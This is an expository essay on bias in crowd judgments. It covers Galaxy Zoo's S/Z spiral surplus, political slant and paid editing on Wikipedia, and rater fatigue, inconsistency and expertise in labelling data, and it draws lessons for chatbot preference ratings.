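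In *Galaxy Zoo*, Land, Slosar and colleagues (2008) counted 18,471 S galaxies and 17,100 Z galaxies among those on which more than 80% of the votes agreed, a gap that chance would almost never produce. Volunteers in general clicked the S button more often, so a handful of pranksters couldn't explain the gap. Giving more weight to people who usually agreed with the majority made no significant difference to the classifications, and such weighting can't correct a bias that the majority shares.

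To test whether S galaxies were more common or the volunteers were biased towards choosing S, the researchers used mirror images, which turn an S into a Z. If S galaxies were more common, Z should lead among the reflected pictures, but if the volunteers were biased, S should still lead.

The researchers put 91,303 galaxies back on the website in black and white, in both ordinary and mirrored versions. They collected new votes on both versions at the same time because volunteers' behaviour changed measurably from month to month, especially after a newsletter brought a surge of visitors. In an effectively random sample, volunteers' votes yielded 923 clear S galaxies and 839 clear Z galaxies from the ordinary pictures, and 905 S and 864 Z from the mirrored ones, so S led in both versions. When the researchers kept only galaxies that passed the 80% mark in both versions, 739 of each type remained.

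The classifications of individual galaxies were still sound, because a clear galaxy would have ended up in the wrong group only if about 35 separate volunteers had all made the same mistake. The bias just made S galaxies slightly more likely to reach the 80% mark. Land and colleagues corrected for this by lowering the mark for Z galaxies to 78%, which gave 18,467 Z and 18,471 S. They called the correction crude, since the bias might be stronger for faint or distant galaxies.

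More volunteers would not have solved the problem. Suppose a galaxy is so faint that 82% of people would press the right button if its arms curved like an S, but only 78% if they curved like a Z. With 39 votes per galaxy, about 60% of such S galaxies and 35% of such Z galaxies would pass the 80% mark. With 1,000 votes per galaxy, the figures would be about 95% and 6%. Extra votes reduce the effect of chance on each galaxy's score, so whether a borderline galaxy passes depends almost entirely on the bias.

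Hayes, Davis and Silva (2016), in *On the nature and correction of the spurious S-wise spiral galaxy winding bias*, later traced the extra S votes to volunteers who might otherwise have called a galaxy elliptical or edge-on. Volunteers hardly ever disagreed about which way a galaxy's arms curved, but they did disagree about whether it had visible arms. When the picture was unclear, those who saw arms were more likely to see an S.

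To test this, Hayes and colleagues used one program to determine the direction of the arms and another to pick out the spirals. When they gave the first program mirrored pictures, it reversed its answer for all but five of 29,250 galaxies. The second program used only measurements that contained no information about direction. The table shows the results when software replaced the volunteers at either step, with the same cutoff for what counted as a spiral.

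| Who picked the spirals | Who read the direction | S galaxies | Z galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | Volunteers | 25,625 | 24,572 |
| Volunteers | Software | 25,417 | 24,780 |
| Software | Volunteers | 19,829 | 19,743 |
| Software | Software | 19,800 | 19,772 |

Using unbiased software to read the direction of the spirals removed only part of the surplus, because volunteers had already classified too many S galaxies as spirals. When software selected the spirals instead, the surplus almost disappeared, even though volunteers still read the direction. Checking only whether volunteers read directions correctly would have missed most of the problem.

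Astronomers still disagree about the asymmetry. *Reanalysis of the spin direction distribution of Galaxy Zoo SDSS spiral galaxies* (2023) argues that some of it is real, because the more common direction flips between opposite halves of the sky, whereas a bias in picking galaxies should favour the same direction everywhere. Even if that is right, it doesn't explain why volunteers kept favouring S in the mirrored pictures.

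### From galaxies to chatbot answers

A developer can run a version of the mirror test on preference labels by showing a rater the same two answers in both orders. A rater who favours the left side will then contradict themselves. But swapping the order can't reveal a preference for long answers, because the same answer is longer in both orders. Testing for that requires rewriting one of the answers, which may change more than its length.

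Correcting a shared bias is harder still. Lukyanenko and colleagues note that people who are consistently wrong can be as useful as people who are consistently right, because researchers can reverse a predictable error. To do that, researchers need to know the right answer, or at least the right proportions. Land and colleagues had good reason to expect equal numbers of S and Z galaxies, but nobody knows what share of people should prefer a warm answer to a blunt one.

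It is also unclear who would volunteer to rate chatbots. Sauermann and Franzoni suggest that unpaid help may be limited to subjects that overlap with hobbies, such as astronomy and birdwatching, or that address widely recognised needs, such as health. For dull topics, Sauermann said in a Georgia Tech news release, "people may just prefer to watch television." Volunteers might be enthusiasts for the technology or, on contested subjects, people with a view to promote.

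Galaxy Zoo's volunteers were mostly men and mostly graduates. That probably mattered little for classifying galaxies, because a galaxy's shape doesn't depend on who is looking at it. But the same volunteers might rate a chatbot's advice on a family quarrel differently from other people.

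## Wikipedia: how unpaid contributors select themselves and what slant results

Galaxy Zoo's researchers could expose a bias that its volunteers shared by flipping a picture. Wikipedia's volunteers have to decide how much space each side deserves in an article on a subject such as abortion, with no similar test for bias and no answer key. The site keeps a public record of their edits. Under a policy called neutral point of view, they are supposed to represent the significant views in reliable published sources fairly and in proportion.

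### Who edits

Wikipedia had about 129 million registered accounts across all its language editions in April 2026, but only about 633,000 (0.5%) had edited in the previous 30 days. As in citizen science, a small minority does most of the work. Sorin Matei and Brian Britt (2017) estimated that 1% of editors supplied about 77% of the content in the site's first ten years. Kane (2011) found a similar pattern in the article on the 2007 Virginia Tech massacre, where the most active tenth of contributors wrote more than 60% of the article and 69% of contributors edited it only once or twice.

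The Signpost (2026), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's editors, reported that new registrations fell from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025, while the number of edits rose by 37%. It concluded that a shrinking group is doing more of the work. That may be right, but the figures are for edits and new accounts, and the number of active editors may not have fallen along with registrations.

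In the 2024 survey by the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts the site, 80% of editors worldwide identified as men, 14% as women and 5% as gender diverse. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia is missing people and perspectives* (2025) reports that 16–18% of American editors are women. Only 3% of American editors are Black, compared with 14.2% of the population, and 3.2% are Hispanic, compared with 19.5%. The English edition's editors come mostly from North America and Western Europe, according to The Signpost. In an earlier Foundation survey, 85% of contributors had some education beyond secondary school, and the most active editors tended to be more educated than the rest.

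Editors also choose whether to answer surveys. Tilman Bayer, who reviews research on Wikipedia, cites a 2012 analysis that corrected for this and estimated that 22.7% of American editors in 2008 were women, well above the usual figures. Editors' politics are harder to establish. In *New survey of over 100,000 Wikipedia users*, Bayer (2024) found that a 2023 questionnaire in eight languages had more respondents left of centre than right, along with a substantial group at the far-right end of the scale. But the respondents included people who only read Wikipedia, and only 10,576 of the 100,332 people who started the questionnaire finished it.

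### Slant in the choice of words

An unrepresentative group of editors can still write neutral articles. To find out whether Wikipedia's articles were slanted, the economists Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu borrowed a method that Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010) had developed for newspapers. It uses 1,000 phrases that members of one party in the US Congress say more often than members of the other. Republicans, for instance, tend to say "death tax" where Democrats say "estate tax". An article's slant score is below zero if its phrases resemble those of Democrats and above zero if they resemble those of Republicans.

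A 2012 study measured slant in 28,382 Wikipedia articles on US politics. Older articles mostly leaned Democratic, and the average moved towards neutral over time. According to Kellogg Insight's *Is Wikipedia Biased?*, revisions contributed only slightly to this shift. Most of it came from newer articles, which had less slant or leaned the other way. Wikipedia as a whole could therefore look more balanced even though many of its old articles had changed little.

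*Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?* (Greenstein and Zhu, 2018) compares Wikipedia with Encyclopaedia Britannica, which relies on experts and paid editors. Greenstein and Zhu matched 3,918 pairs of articles, each pair on the same political topic, collected on June 8, 2012. Besides slant, they measured *bias*, the size of the slant regardless of direction. Two articles with slants of −0.3 and +0.3 have an average slant of zero but an average bias of 0.3.

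Wikipedia and Britannica both leaned Democratic, but Wikipedia leaned further and had more bias. The difference in slant was statistically significant in only four of 23 subject categories. Wikipedia was more Democratic on civil rights, corporations and government, and more Republican on immigration.

Much of the gap came from article length. Wikipedia's articles averaged 4,113 words and Britannica's 1,778, and a longer article has more chances to include a partisan phrase. About 73% of the Wikipedia articles contained at least one, and 34% of Britannica's did. Per word, Wikipedia was slightly closer to neutral. The per-article comparison matters more for people who read whole articles, since they see every slanted phrase, and the per-word comparison matters more for people who read only the opening paragraphs.

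Wikipedia articles with more revisions had less bias. Doubling the number of revisions was associated with a drop in bias of about 0.01, and doubling the length with a rise of about 0.02. By these rounded estimates, an article that doubles in length needs about four times as many revisions to stay equally biased. The average article in the sample had 1,924 revisions by 839 contributors, which Greenstein and Zhu judged too few to remove its bias. Only the most heavily revised articles came close to Britannica's level of bias.

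The researchers didn't assign revisions at random, so something else about popular topics might explain the pattern. Comparing each article with its Britannica counterpart partly addresses this problem, because a topic that attracts loaded language should do so in both encyclopaedias. It doesn't remove differences that affect only Wikipedia, such as famous topics attracting more careful editors. The choice of phrases seems to matter less. A copy editor found that 638 of the 1,000 phrases had a substitute with a different slant, and the results held when the researchers used only those 638.

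### How opposing editors correct each other

The usual explanation for the effect of revisions is that people with different views undo one another's excesses. Kane and Fichman (2009) described two camps arguing over gun control on Wikipedia who agreed on wording for each side's position, though neither persuaded the other. Articles by politically mixed groups also tend to get higher quality ratings from Wikipedia's community than articles by like-minded groups or by moderates.

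*Ideological Segregation among Online Collaborators* (Greenstein, Gu and Zhu, 2016) found that Wikipedia contributors tend to edit articles that slant against their own views. Their edits also became less extreme as they gained experience, and the most extreme contributors changed the most.

The published version of the study, *Ideology and Composition Among an Online Crowd*, attributes between 80% and 90% of the moderation in content to changes in who took part, as biased contributors contributed less, and the rest to people moderating their views. Arguments may still have driven some biased contributors away, since an editor whose changes others keep removing has a reason to give up.

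Adding editors does not by itself make an article balanced. Suppose 70% of the people interested in a topic lean left and 30% lean right, and the article's editors are a random draw from them. With three editors, there is a 34% chance that all of them lean left. With ten, the chance is under 3%, so someone will almost certainly be there to object. But the average group still leans left by 70 to 30, whatever its size. Whether an objector succeeds depends on the rules and on stamina. Long edit wars on Wikipedia have often ended because one side was exhausted or outnumbered, or because an outsider intervened, and the better argument did not necessarily win.

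### When one side leaves

The Croatian edition shows what can happen when a dominant group drives out its opponents. Far-right nationalists controlled it from about 2011 to 2020. Some were administrators, and they blocked editors who objected. An investigation published by the Wikimedia Foundation in 2021 found that the group had spread disinformation, including revisionist accounts of the Holocaust. Editors revised the articles many times, but they largely agreed with one another.

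Departures can also make an encyclopaedia more accurate. Sverrir Steinsson (2023) studied how the English edition changed its treatment of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Editors sympathetic to fringe views lost most of the early disputes over ambiguous rules, and many of them left. Their opponents then won later disputes more easily, and articles became steadily firmer in rejecting fringe claims. Some Americans see the result as liberal. The articles did move away from the midpoint between the two camps, but on questions such as whether homeopathy works, the midpoint was inaccurate. A measure of slant alone can't distinguish this case from the Croatian one.

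### Newer measurements and the replies to them

Rozado (2024), in *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?*, collected 1,628 politically significant terms, mostly names of people and organisations, and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo rate the sentiment towards them in a random sample of Wikipedia paragraphs that mention them. Sentiment was somewhat more negative towards right-leaning figures than left-leaning ones among US presidents, members of Congress, governors, Supreme Court justices and journalists, and among prime ministers of Western countries. He found no such difference for American think tanks, and only a negligible one for British members of parliament.

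Bayer, in a 2024 review also titled *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?*, took the results seriously but disputed their meaning. Rozado hadn't checked the model's ratings against those of human experts, although he had confirmed that it gave sensible results for words such as "compassion" and "corruption". Eight of the ten groups of people and organisations were American, so the study partly judged an international encyclopaedia by an American standard. Rozado also assumed that an unbiased Wikipedia would treat left and right alike on average. Wikipedia's policy is instead to reflect reliable sources fairly, so if those sources are more negative about one side, a faithful article will be too. Bayer compares this with the list of Fields Medal winners, which is 97% male because of the gender imbalance in mathematics, not because editors left women out.

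This moves the dispute to which sources count as reliable, which editors also decide. According to AllSides, a company that rates the political lean of news outlets, Wikipedia classifies 84% of the outlets that AllSides rates as left or leaning left as "generally reliable". It classifies 22 of 29 right-leaning outlets as "generally unreliable" or places them under stronger restrictions. The right-leaning outlets may be less accurate, and these figures don't show whether they are. If the classification is slanted, though, editors who follow the rules carefully will reproduce the slant in thousands of articles, and arguing over one article won't remove it.

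*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) used a less American sample of 1,394 government members from around the world. Each politician received the scores that political experts had given their party on nine dimensions, including economic policy, immigration and equality for LGBT people. Four AI models judged whether each politician's Wikipedia article was biased for or against them, on a scale from −2 to +2. The models also judged the same politicians' articles on Grokipedia, an encyclopaedia launched in October 2025 and written by xAI's model Grok.

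On average, the judges called 29.7% of the Wikipedia articles biased. The articles slightly favoured politicians from socially liberal parties. An increase of one standard deviation in a party's support for LGBT equality was associated with a rating 0.077 points more favourable, and for openness to immigration the figure was 0.036. Economic left–right position had no significant effect. This doesn't directly contradict Rozado, who looked at mentions across all of Wikipedia, but it suggests that Wikipedia's treatment of politicians doesn't generally show a simple left–right lean.

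The share of articles called neutral depended heavily on the judge:

| Judge | Wikipedia articles rated neutral | Grokipedia articles rated neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 34.7% | 15.2% |
| Grok | 70.0% | 65.6% |
| Mistral | 86.7% | 79.2% |
| DeepSeek | 89.7% | 84.2% |

The average of 29.7% is therefore weak evidence of how much bias a human reader would find, especially since Vlahos and colleagues haven't compared the judges with people. The comparison between the encyclopaedias is more reliable, because all four judges, including the model that wrote Grokipedia, rated it less neutral than Wikipedia.

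Koch and Posztos (2026) reached a similar result with a different method in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*. They used a text classifier to estimate, sentence by sentence, whether the author of a politician's biography supported conservatives or liberals, then compared these estimates with the voting records of 1,022 current and former members of Congress. On both encyclopaedias, the more conservative the politician, the more conservative the author seemed, but the relationship was about twice as steep on Grokipedia. For example, Wikipedia reports that the governor of Ohio signed an abortion ban, while Grokipedia introduces the same event by calling him "a longstanding pro-life advocate".

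Many editors cutting one another's embellishments would produce this difference, but so would many other things that distinguish the two sites, including their instructions and sources. The classifier also can't always tell a biography that supports a politician from one that only describes the politician's positions. Koch and Posztos think this partly explains why the relationship exists on Wikipedia at all.

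Any slant in Wikipedia can also reach AI models without passing through a rater, because developers train models on Wikipedia (Pew Research Center, 2026). Rozado found a mild to moderate correlation between the associations of political names in Wikipedia and those in the numerical word representations that OpenAI's software produces. He acknowledges that something else, such as news coverage, could have shaped both.

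### Awards and invitations

Other researchers have tried to change who contributes, and how much, without paying anyone. Michael Restivo and Arnout van de Rijt (2012) tested the barnstar, a small picture that Wikipedia editors post on one another's pages as thanks. They took 200 editors from the most productive 1%, none of whom had a barnstar, and gave one to each editor in a randomly chosen half. Over the next 90 days, the recipients were 60% more productive than the others. They were also six times as likely to receive further barnstars from other editors, who presumably didn't know about the experiment.

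In a second experiment, published in 2014, Restivo and van de Rijt gave awards to randomly selected editors at several levels of activity. Only the most active editors did more work afterwards. Less active editors who received an award were, if anything, less likely to stay. Such awards therefore increase the amount of work but also concentrate it among the editors who already do the most, which gives any slant they have more weight.

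Jana Gallus (2017) had more success with newcomers on the German edition. Her experiment covered 4,007 newcomers and gave a random selection of them an award with no monetary value that publicly welcomed their contributions. The award raised the share who stayed active in the following month by about 20%, and some of the effect lasted for a year. The result may differ because the award came from established editors and appeared on a public list. An award that helps newcomers stay can widen the group of regular editors, but only among the kinds of people who already sign up.

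Yan Chen and colleagues emailed 3,974 academic economists who hadn't signed up to contribute and asked them to comment on Wikipedia articles in their field, varying what the message said about the benefits. With the basic message, 45% said they were willing to comment. Mentioning that the articles were likely to cite the economist's own work raised that share by 13%, to about 51%. The economists wrote longer and better comments when the article closely matched their expertise and when the researchers promised public acknowledgement.

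Of these experiments, only the one with economists found a way to improve quality. Its most effective appeal could also introduce slant, because experts who volunteer hoping to be cited have a reason to recommend their own work. None of the experiments measured political slant.

### Payments that readers can't see

Some contributors to Wikipedia are paid by the people they write about. In 2013, volunteers blocked more than 250 accounts that they linked to Wiki-PR, a company that wrote and edited articles for clients. The next year, the Wikimedia Foundation changed its terms of use to require paid editors to name their employer and client, but many still don't. In 2015, volunteers uncovered a network they called Orangemoody, blocked 381 accounts and deleted 210 articles. Its members had approached businesses and artists whose draft articles Wikipedia had rejected, and offered to get the drafts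 published for a fee. Some then charged a monthly fee to protect the article.

In these cases, payment determines both what someone writes and which articles exist. Using many accounts also corrupts the process that is supposed to correct slant, since one paid person can pose as several volunteers who agree. Although other editors can answer that person's arguments, they can't allow for a financial interest they don't know about.

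Nobody knows how much of Wikipedia's content comes from undisclosed paid editors, because the successful ones go unnoticed. In randomised experiments, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow (2015) added true facts, some flattering and some unflattering, to the articles of sitting US senators. Editors were 36% more likely to remove the unflattering facts than the flattering ones within 12 hours. Citing a source helped a fact survive but didn't eliminate the difference. The researchers found no such bias when they repeated the test on senators who had recently retired or died. Editing by interested parties could explain this pattern.

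If editors were generally reluctant to criticise people, they should have protected the retired senators too. Staff or supporters who watch a sitting senator's article would explain the difference, but the experiments don't show who removed the facts or whether they were paid to do it. The slant favoured senators of both parties, so a comparison of Democrats with Republicans would have missed it.

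### Raters who never meet

A person who rates chatbot answers usually works alone and never learns what the other raters chose. If a rater prefers an answer because it mocks the other side of the gun debate, nobody from that side reads the label and objects. A developer can recruit raters with opposing views, but each only adds another vote. Raters have to choose between answers the model has written, so they can't write a version that states both positions, as the two camps on Wikipedia did.

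Working alone may also keep strongly partisan raters active for longer. On Wikipedia, biased contributors tended to contribute less over time, perhaps partly because other people kept reversing their edits. Nobody challenges a rater's labels, and the most committed raters may be the last to get bored. To find out whether this is happening, a developer would have to record who stops rating as well as who starts.

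When raters disagree, developers could restore some of the argument by showing them each other's reasons and asking them to choose again. This would take more time, and a minority might just give way, as exhausted editors do on Wikipedia. If developers kept both sets of choices, they could check whether it was usually the minority that switched.

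## Repeated and side-by-side ratings: fatigue, inconsistency and expertise

A researcher can compare raters by giving several of them the same item, or check one rater's consistency by giving that person the same item twice. The results need careful interpretation because fatigue, carelessness and unusual opinions can all produce the same pattern of disagreement.

### Fatigue, practice and harder items

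Three undergraduates, all native speakers of Setswana, labelled 3,565 tweets in the language as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or impossible to classify. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) tracked how well the students agreed as they worked through seven batches of 500 between March and May. Their kappa score, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. With five labels, this means any two students agreed on about 94% of the tweets at first and 68% at the end.

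The students also began to give the same label to more tweets in a row. These runs averaged about 1.4 or 1.5 tweets for each student during training, and 1.7 to 1.9 by the last two batches. The runs lengthened steadily for two of the students and less consistently for the third. Abdulmumin and colleagues see this as a sign of labelling without much thought.

Longer runs can also come from the tweets themselves. If tweets arrive in random order, a rater who reads every one will have an average run of:

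1 / (1 − sum of p² over all labels)

Here p is the share of tweets that get each label. The final labels were about 43% neutral, 42% negative and 15% positive, which gives an average run of 1.6. In a batch that was 60% neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive, the average would be about 1.85 even without autopilot. The researchers checked whether some tweets were harder, and found that a tweet's length and its resemblance to a related language made little difference to agreement. These checks would not detect irony, which they think explains much of the confusion between negative and neutral.

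The students seem to have sped up more from practice than from fatigue. Their median time per label fell from about 20 seconds during training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch. They sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement stayed high. Agreement dropped most sharply between the fourth and fifth batches, from 0.82 to 0.64, after their speed had levelled off.

Timing was the best predictor of agreement. Kappa was 0.98 when all three students labelled a tweet within a minute of one another, compared with 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. The fifth batch coincided with university tests and deadlines, and the last one took a month. Because the slow batches were also the late ones, we can't tell from these records whether agreement fell because of fatigue, exam pressure or standards that drifted apart over the weeks. The students may also have reached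 the near-perfect score by talking to each other. They labelled 901 tweets within a minute of one another, so they were clearly working at the same time, although the software hid their labels from each other.

Evidence on fatigue within a single sitting covers many more people. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) examined CIFAR-10H, a record of 2,571 crowdworkers who each sorted 200 small pictures into ten categories such as cats and trucks. Average accuracy was 94.9%, and only 18 workers did more than ten percentage points worse on the second hundred pictures than on the first. Other workers stayed accurate on the same pictures, so harder pictures don't explain the declines. Nine of the 18 had passed the attention checks.

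The declines varied between workers. One worker was almost perfect for about 120 pictures and then got sharply worse. Another fell to about 15% accuracy for a short stretch and recovered completely, which looks more like an interruption than tiredness. A third improved over the first few pictures, stayed near perfect for most of the session, then declined and partly recovered. Practice and fatigue can therefore both affect the same rater within an hour or so.

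Serious decline was therefore rare, but sorting a small picture takes much less concentration than comparing two long answers. Professional training doesn't prevent decline either. Mou and colleagues cite an analysis of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists, whose first drafts differed more from the final versions as the day went on. The gap narrowed around lunchtime, though less so towards the end of the week. Similarity to the final version isn't the same as accuracy, and the mix of cases may also change during the day.

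Some raters put in little effort even before they get tired. Psychologists call this *satisficing*, which means settling for an acceptable answer instead of making the effort to find the best one. A satisficing rater might read the first answer, find it acceptable and choose it without reading the second. Jon Krosnick, who studies how people answer surveys, argued in 1991 that people do this more when a question is hard and their motivation is low. Fatigue, boredom or a belief that nobody will check can all encourage satisficing.

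A developer could separate these causes by giving each rater the items in a different random order, so that hard items don't fall mostly at the end, and by assigning breaks at random. Raters who are learning get faster without getting worse. Tired raters get worse but should improve after a break, which won't help raters who decided at the start that the job wasn't worth much effort.

### Asking the same person twice

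Some raters contradict themselves because they have no opinion to report. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that ratings of AI models contain many such "non-attitudes". They distinguish these from preferences that a person makes up on the spot, which depend on whatever comes to mind first. They also warn that repeated items can't reveal every problem, because two raters may each be consistent even if one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other takes it to mean comforting.

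The evidence comes from two datasets. In PRISM, people chatted with AI models and scored the answers. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. *PluriHarms* (2026) acknowledges that all its raters were based in the United States and that they judged prompts without seeing a model's response, so its results may not carry over to choices between two answers.

In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone gave inconsistent scores, meaning scores at least 15 points apart, to the same answer from the same model to the same prompt. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences made up on the spot. For example, one person gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could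 seem either balanced or evasive.

These categories depend on the researchers' reading of each case. The 44 cases also don't show how often people contradict themselves, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The paper's estimates of the overall rate in PRISM range from 20% of closely matching pairs in the main analysis to 55% in a check on a much larger set.

Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers looked for different wordings of the same request. They found three such pairs, and 16.7% of the time a rater's two scores were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. But the group's average scores for those two prompts also differed by about 15 points, so many raters may have noticed a real difference that the one researcher who matched the prompts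 did not.

### Who goes when inconsistent raters are removed

The paper's most striking results use a different measure of inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy. For every theme in which a rater had scored at least five prompts, they calculated:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected for a random selection of that rater's scores

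Variance measures how spread out a set of scores is. The ratio divides the variance of a rater's scores within a theme by the variance of their scores on unrelated prompts. A ratio close to 1 means that the scores are about equally scattered in both cases, while a ratio well below 1 means that the rater scores prompts on the same theme similarly. Most raters averaged below 1.

The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points lower on average than the more consistent half. The paper's abstract wrongly describes this gap as the shift in the mean rating after filtering. If both halves scored equally many prompts, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by about 6.6 points.

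To see how filtering out raters affects labels, the researchers simulated panels of five and labelled each prompt harmful or harmless by majority, with a cutoff of 50. They report that removing the inconsistent raters flipped the label of 18.6% of prompts. According to an appendix, 17 prompts changed label when only the more consistent raters remained, and 11 did when only the less consistent raters remained, so narrowing the pool either way changed some labels. Small panels are sensitive to such changes when raters are closely divided. If 55% of all raters consider a prompt harmful, 41% of five-person panels will still call it harmless.

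The ratio doesn't measure carelessness, so this result doesn't show that careless raters had been hiding how harmful the prompts were. Suppose five prompts about weapons range from a question about a museum piece to a request for bomb-making instructions. A careful rater might score them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. If this rater's scores on other subjects are equally spread out, the ratio is about 1, the same as for someone who clicks at random. A rater who gives all five prompts 90 on seeing the word "weapon" has a ratio of zero. A filter that uses this ratio would keep the second rater and could remove the first.

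Removing "careless" raters can introduce slant. The people removed from PluriHarms would be more lenient on average, so the remaining labels would be stricter, and a model trained on them would probably refuse more requests. The filter would correct an error if the lenient scores came from guessing, but it would remove a point of view if they came from people who had read the prompts and were less worried by them.

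The pattern of scores could help tell these cases apart. People who click at random across the scale average about 50 on every prompt, so they score harmless prompts too high and dangerous ones too low. Tolerant people score both kinds of prompt lower than others do. A developer who looks only at the overall average will miss this difference.

Checking the raters' backgrounds wouldn't reveal the slant either. Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether race, sex, age, education, income, politics, religion and several psychological traits predicted the ratio among 97 raters, and found no clear effect. Inconsistency varied more than four times as much between themes as between people. A developer therefore can't use background to screen for inconsistent raters, and a filtered group could be stricter than the original even with the same mix of ages and political views.

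Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone doesn't explain their results, because inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks. They didn't train reward models on filtered and unfiltered ratings, so the effect of filtering on a finished model remains untested. They recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, which would add about $250 to a $5,000 labelling job. The repeats could provide a basis for pay, and they would measure inconsistency directly without penalising raters who see large differences within a theme.

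### Students and crowdworkers on the same items

In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) compared three groups of raters on a task with an answer key. The raters read Reddit comments and decided whether "they" meant several people, one particular person, or no specific person, as in "any expert worth their salt". Seven were local students who had done well in linguistics classes. The rest came from Prolific, where 41 said they had expertise in English language and 25 made no such claim.

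The students were right 80.8% of the time, although English wasn't their first language. The self-described experts scored 68.5% and the other crowdworkers 69.0%, so workers' claims to expertise didn't predict their accuracy. There were only seven students, so their lead over the self-described experts could be due to chance (p = 0.104).

Hartmann then tried to imitate a researcher choosing good assistants from the students and self-described experts, by removing people who did worse than chance on a few attention-check comments and keeping the more accurate half of the rest. This left 20 of the 48 people, including 18 of the 41 crowdworkers.

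| | Self-described experts on Prolific | Local students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68.5% | 80.8% |
| Cost per 100 labels | $40.98 | $68.75 |
| Cost per 100 correct labels | $59.82 | $85.13 |
| Cost per 100 labels from selected raters | $93.33 | about $241 |

Hartmann concludes that the students were cheaper per usable label, at $68.75 against the crowdworkers' $93.33, but this counts all seven students as usable. The selection applied to the crowdworkers kept only two of the students, which raises the students' cost to the $241 in the table. The crowdworkers were cheaper per correct label, though a project that needs each label to be reliable might still pay more for the students.

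Only about eight of the 23 excluded crowdworkers can have failed the attention checks, because the final 20 were the better half of those who passed. The rest were excluded for ranking in the lower half, which some workers would have done even if everyone had been careful. The exclusions therefore don't show that more than half of the crowdworkers were careless.

Some of the "wrong" answers also exposed a fault in the instructions, which told raters to treat "everyone" and "no one" as plural. Many raters put these words in the category for no specific person, apparently because another part of the instructions supported that choice. Hartmann later revised the categories. The problem affected only three comments, and accepting the raters' answers would have raised the selected group's accuracy only from 78.5% to 79.7%. Still, a company that keeps only the raters who match its answer key may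 lose those who could have pointed out its errors. The best AI model in the study, Kimi K3, followed the instructions more closely and scored 94.5%.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated text-labelling tasks from 14 published political science studies. The three researchers, all doctoral students, independently answered the same yes-or-no question about 100 texts from each study, such as whether a text was about taxes. They also recruited 165 crowd participants, who each labelled 20 texts from one study. On a scale like kappa, the students' agreement with one another averaged 0.61 for the seven tasks with higher agreement and 0.28 for the other seven. In both groups of tasks, crowd participants agreed with the students less than the students agreed with one another.

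However, the two groups had trouble with the same texts. Two randomly chosen crowd participants were about 10 percentage points more likely to disagree on texts the students had disagreed on. Attention and training can't resolve a disagreement if the text or the instructions allow two readings. When the researchers wrote clearer instructions for one task, the students' agreement rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Some of that gain may have come from practice, since the students had helped write the new instructions and were labelling the same texts a second time.

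There was no answer key, so the crowd's lower agreement with the students doesn't prove the crowd was less accurate. The students also had more reason to be careful, because it was their own study.

### Physicians and psychiatrists

Medical experts often disagree about a model's answers too. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians of whether a chatbot's answer met a stated criterion. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. The physicians said the criterion was met 77% of the time. Two physicians answering at random at that rate would disagree on about 35% of cases, so the physicians' agreement was better than chance but far from complete.

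Differences in how strict the physicians were accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their judgments. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outliers, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

Missing information made more difference. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases in which the user's message was ambiguous or left out something important, but on only 13.2% of cases with no such uncertainty. When the message was clear but the medical evidence was uncertain, they disagreed on 13.4%, perhaps because they could agree that the answer should admit the uncertainty. A developer might therefore gain more by writing fuller test cases than by looking for better physicians, though the gain would be limited, since these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

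Some of the remaining disagreement may come from physicians who would judge the same case differently a second time. None of them judged a case twice, but Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies with atypical cells repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) found that three psychiatrists disagreed even after a 90-minute session to align their standards. The psychiatrists rated 360 answers from four AI models to invented messages about mental health, on eight qualities such as empathy and correctness. Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected differences between the answers. They disagreed most about answers involving hallucinations or suicidal thoughts. More detailed test cases would not have settled the psychiatrists'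 overall disagreement.

One of the eight qualities was how clearly the answer set out the chatbot's limits. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers a 2 out of 5 for this, explaining in an interview that an answer earned a high score only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, which few did. A filter for long runs of identical labels would probably have flagged these ratings, which look like the work of someone who had stopped reading. Another psychiatrist was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The first psychiatrist gave a 2 to 96% of the answers that the second gave a 4.

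The study included only three psychiatrists, so it can't show how common each view is in the profession. Its reliability scores may also be low partly because most of the models' answers were similar in quality, which would leave raters few real differences to detect. But the interviews show that at least some of the disagreement was about what a chatbot should do, not about medical facts.

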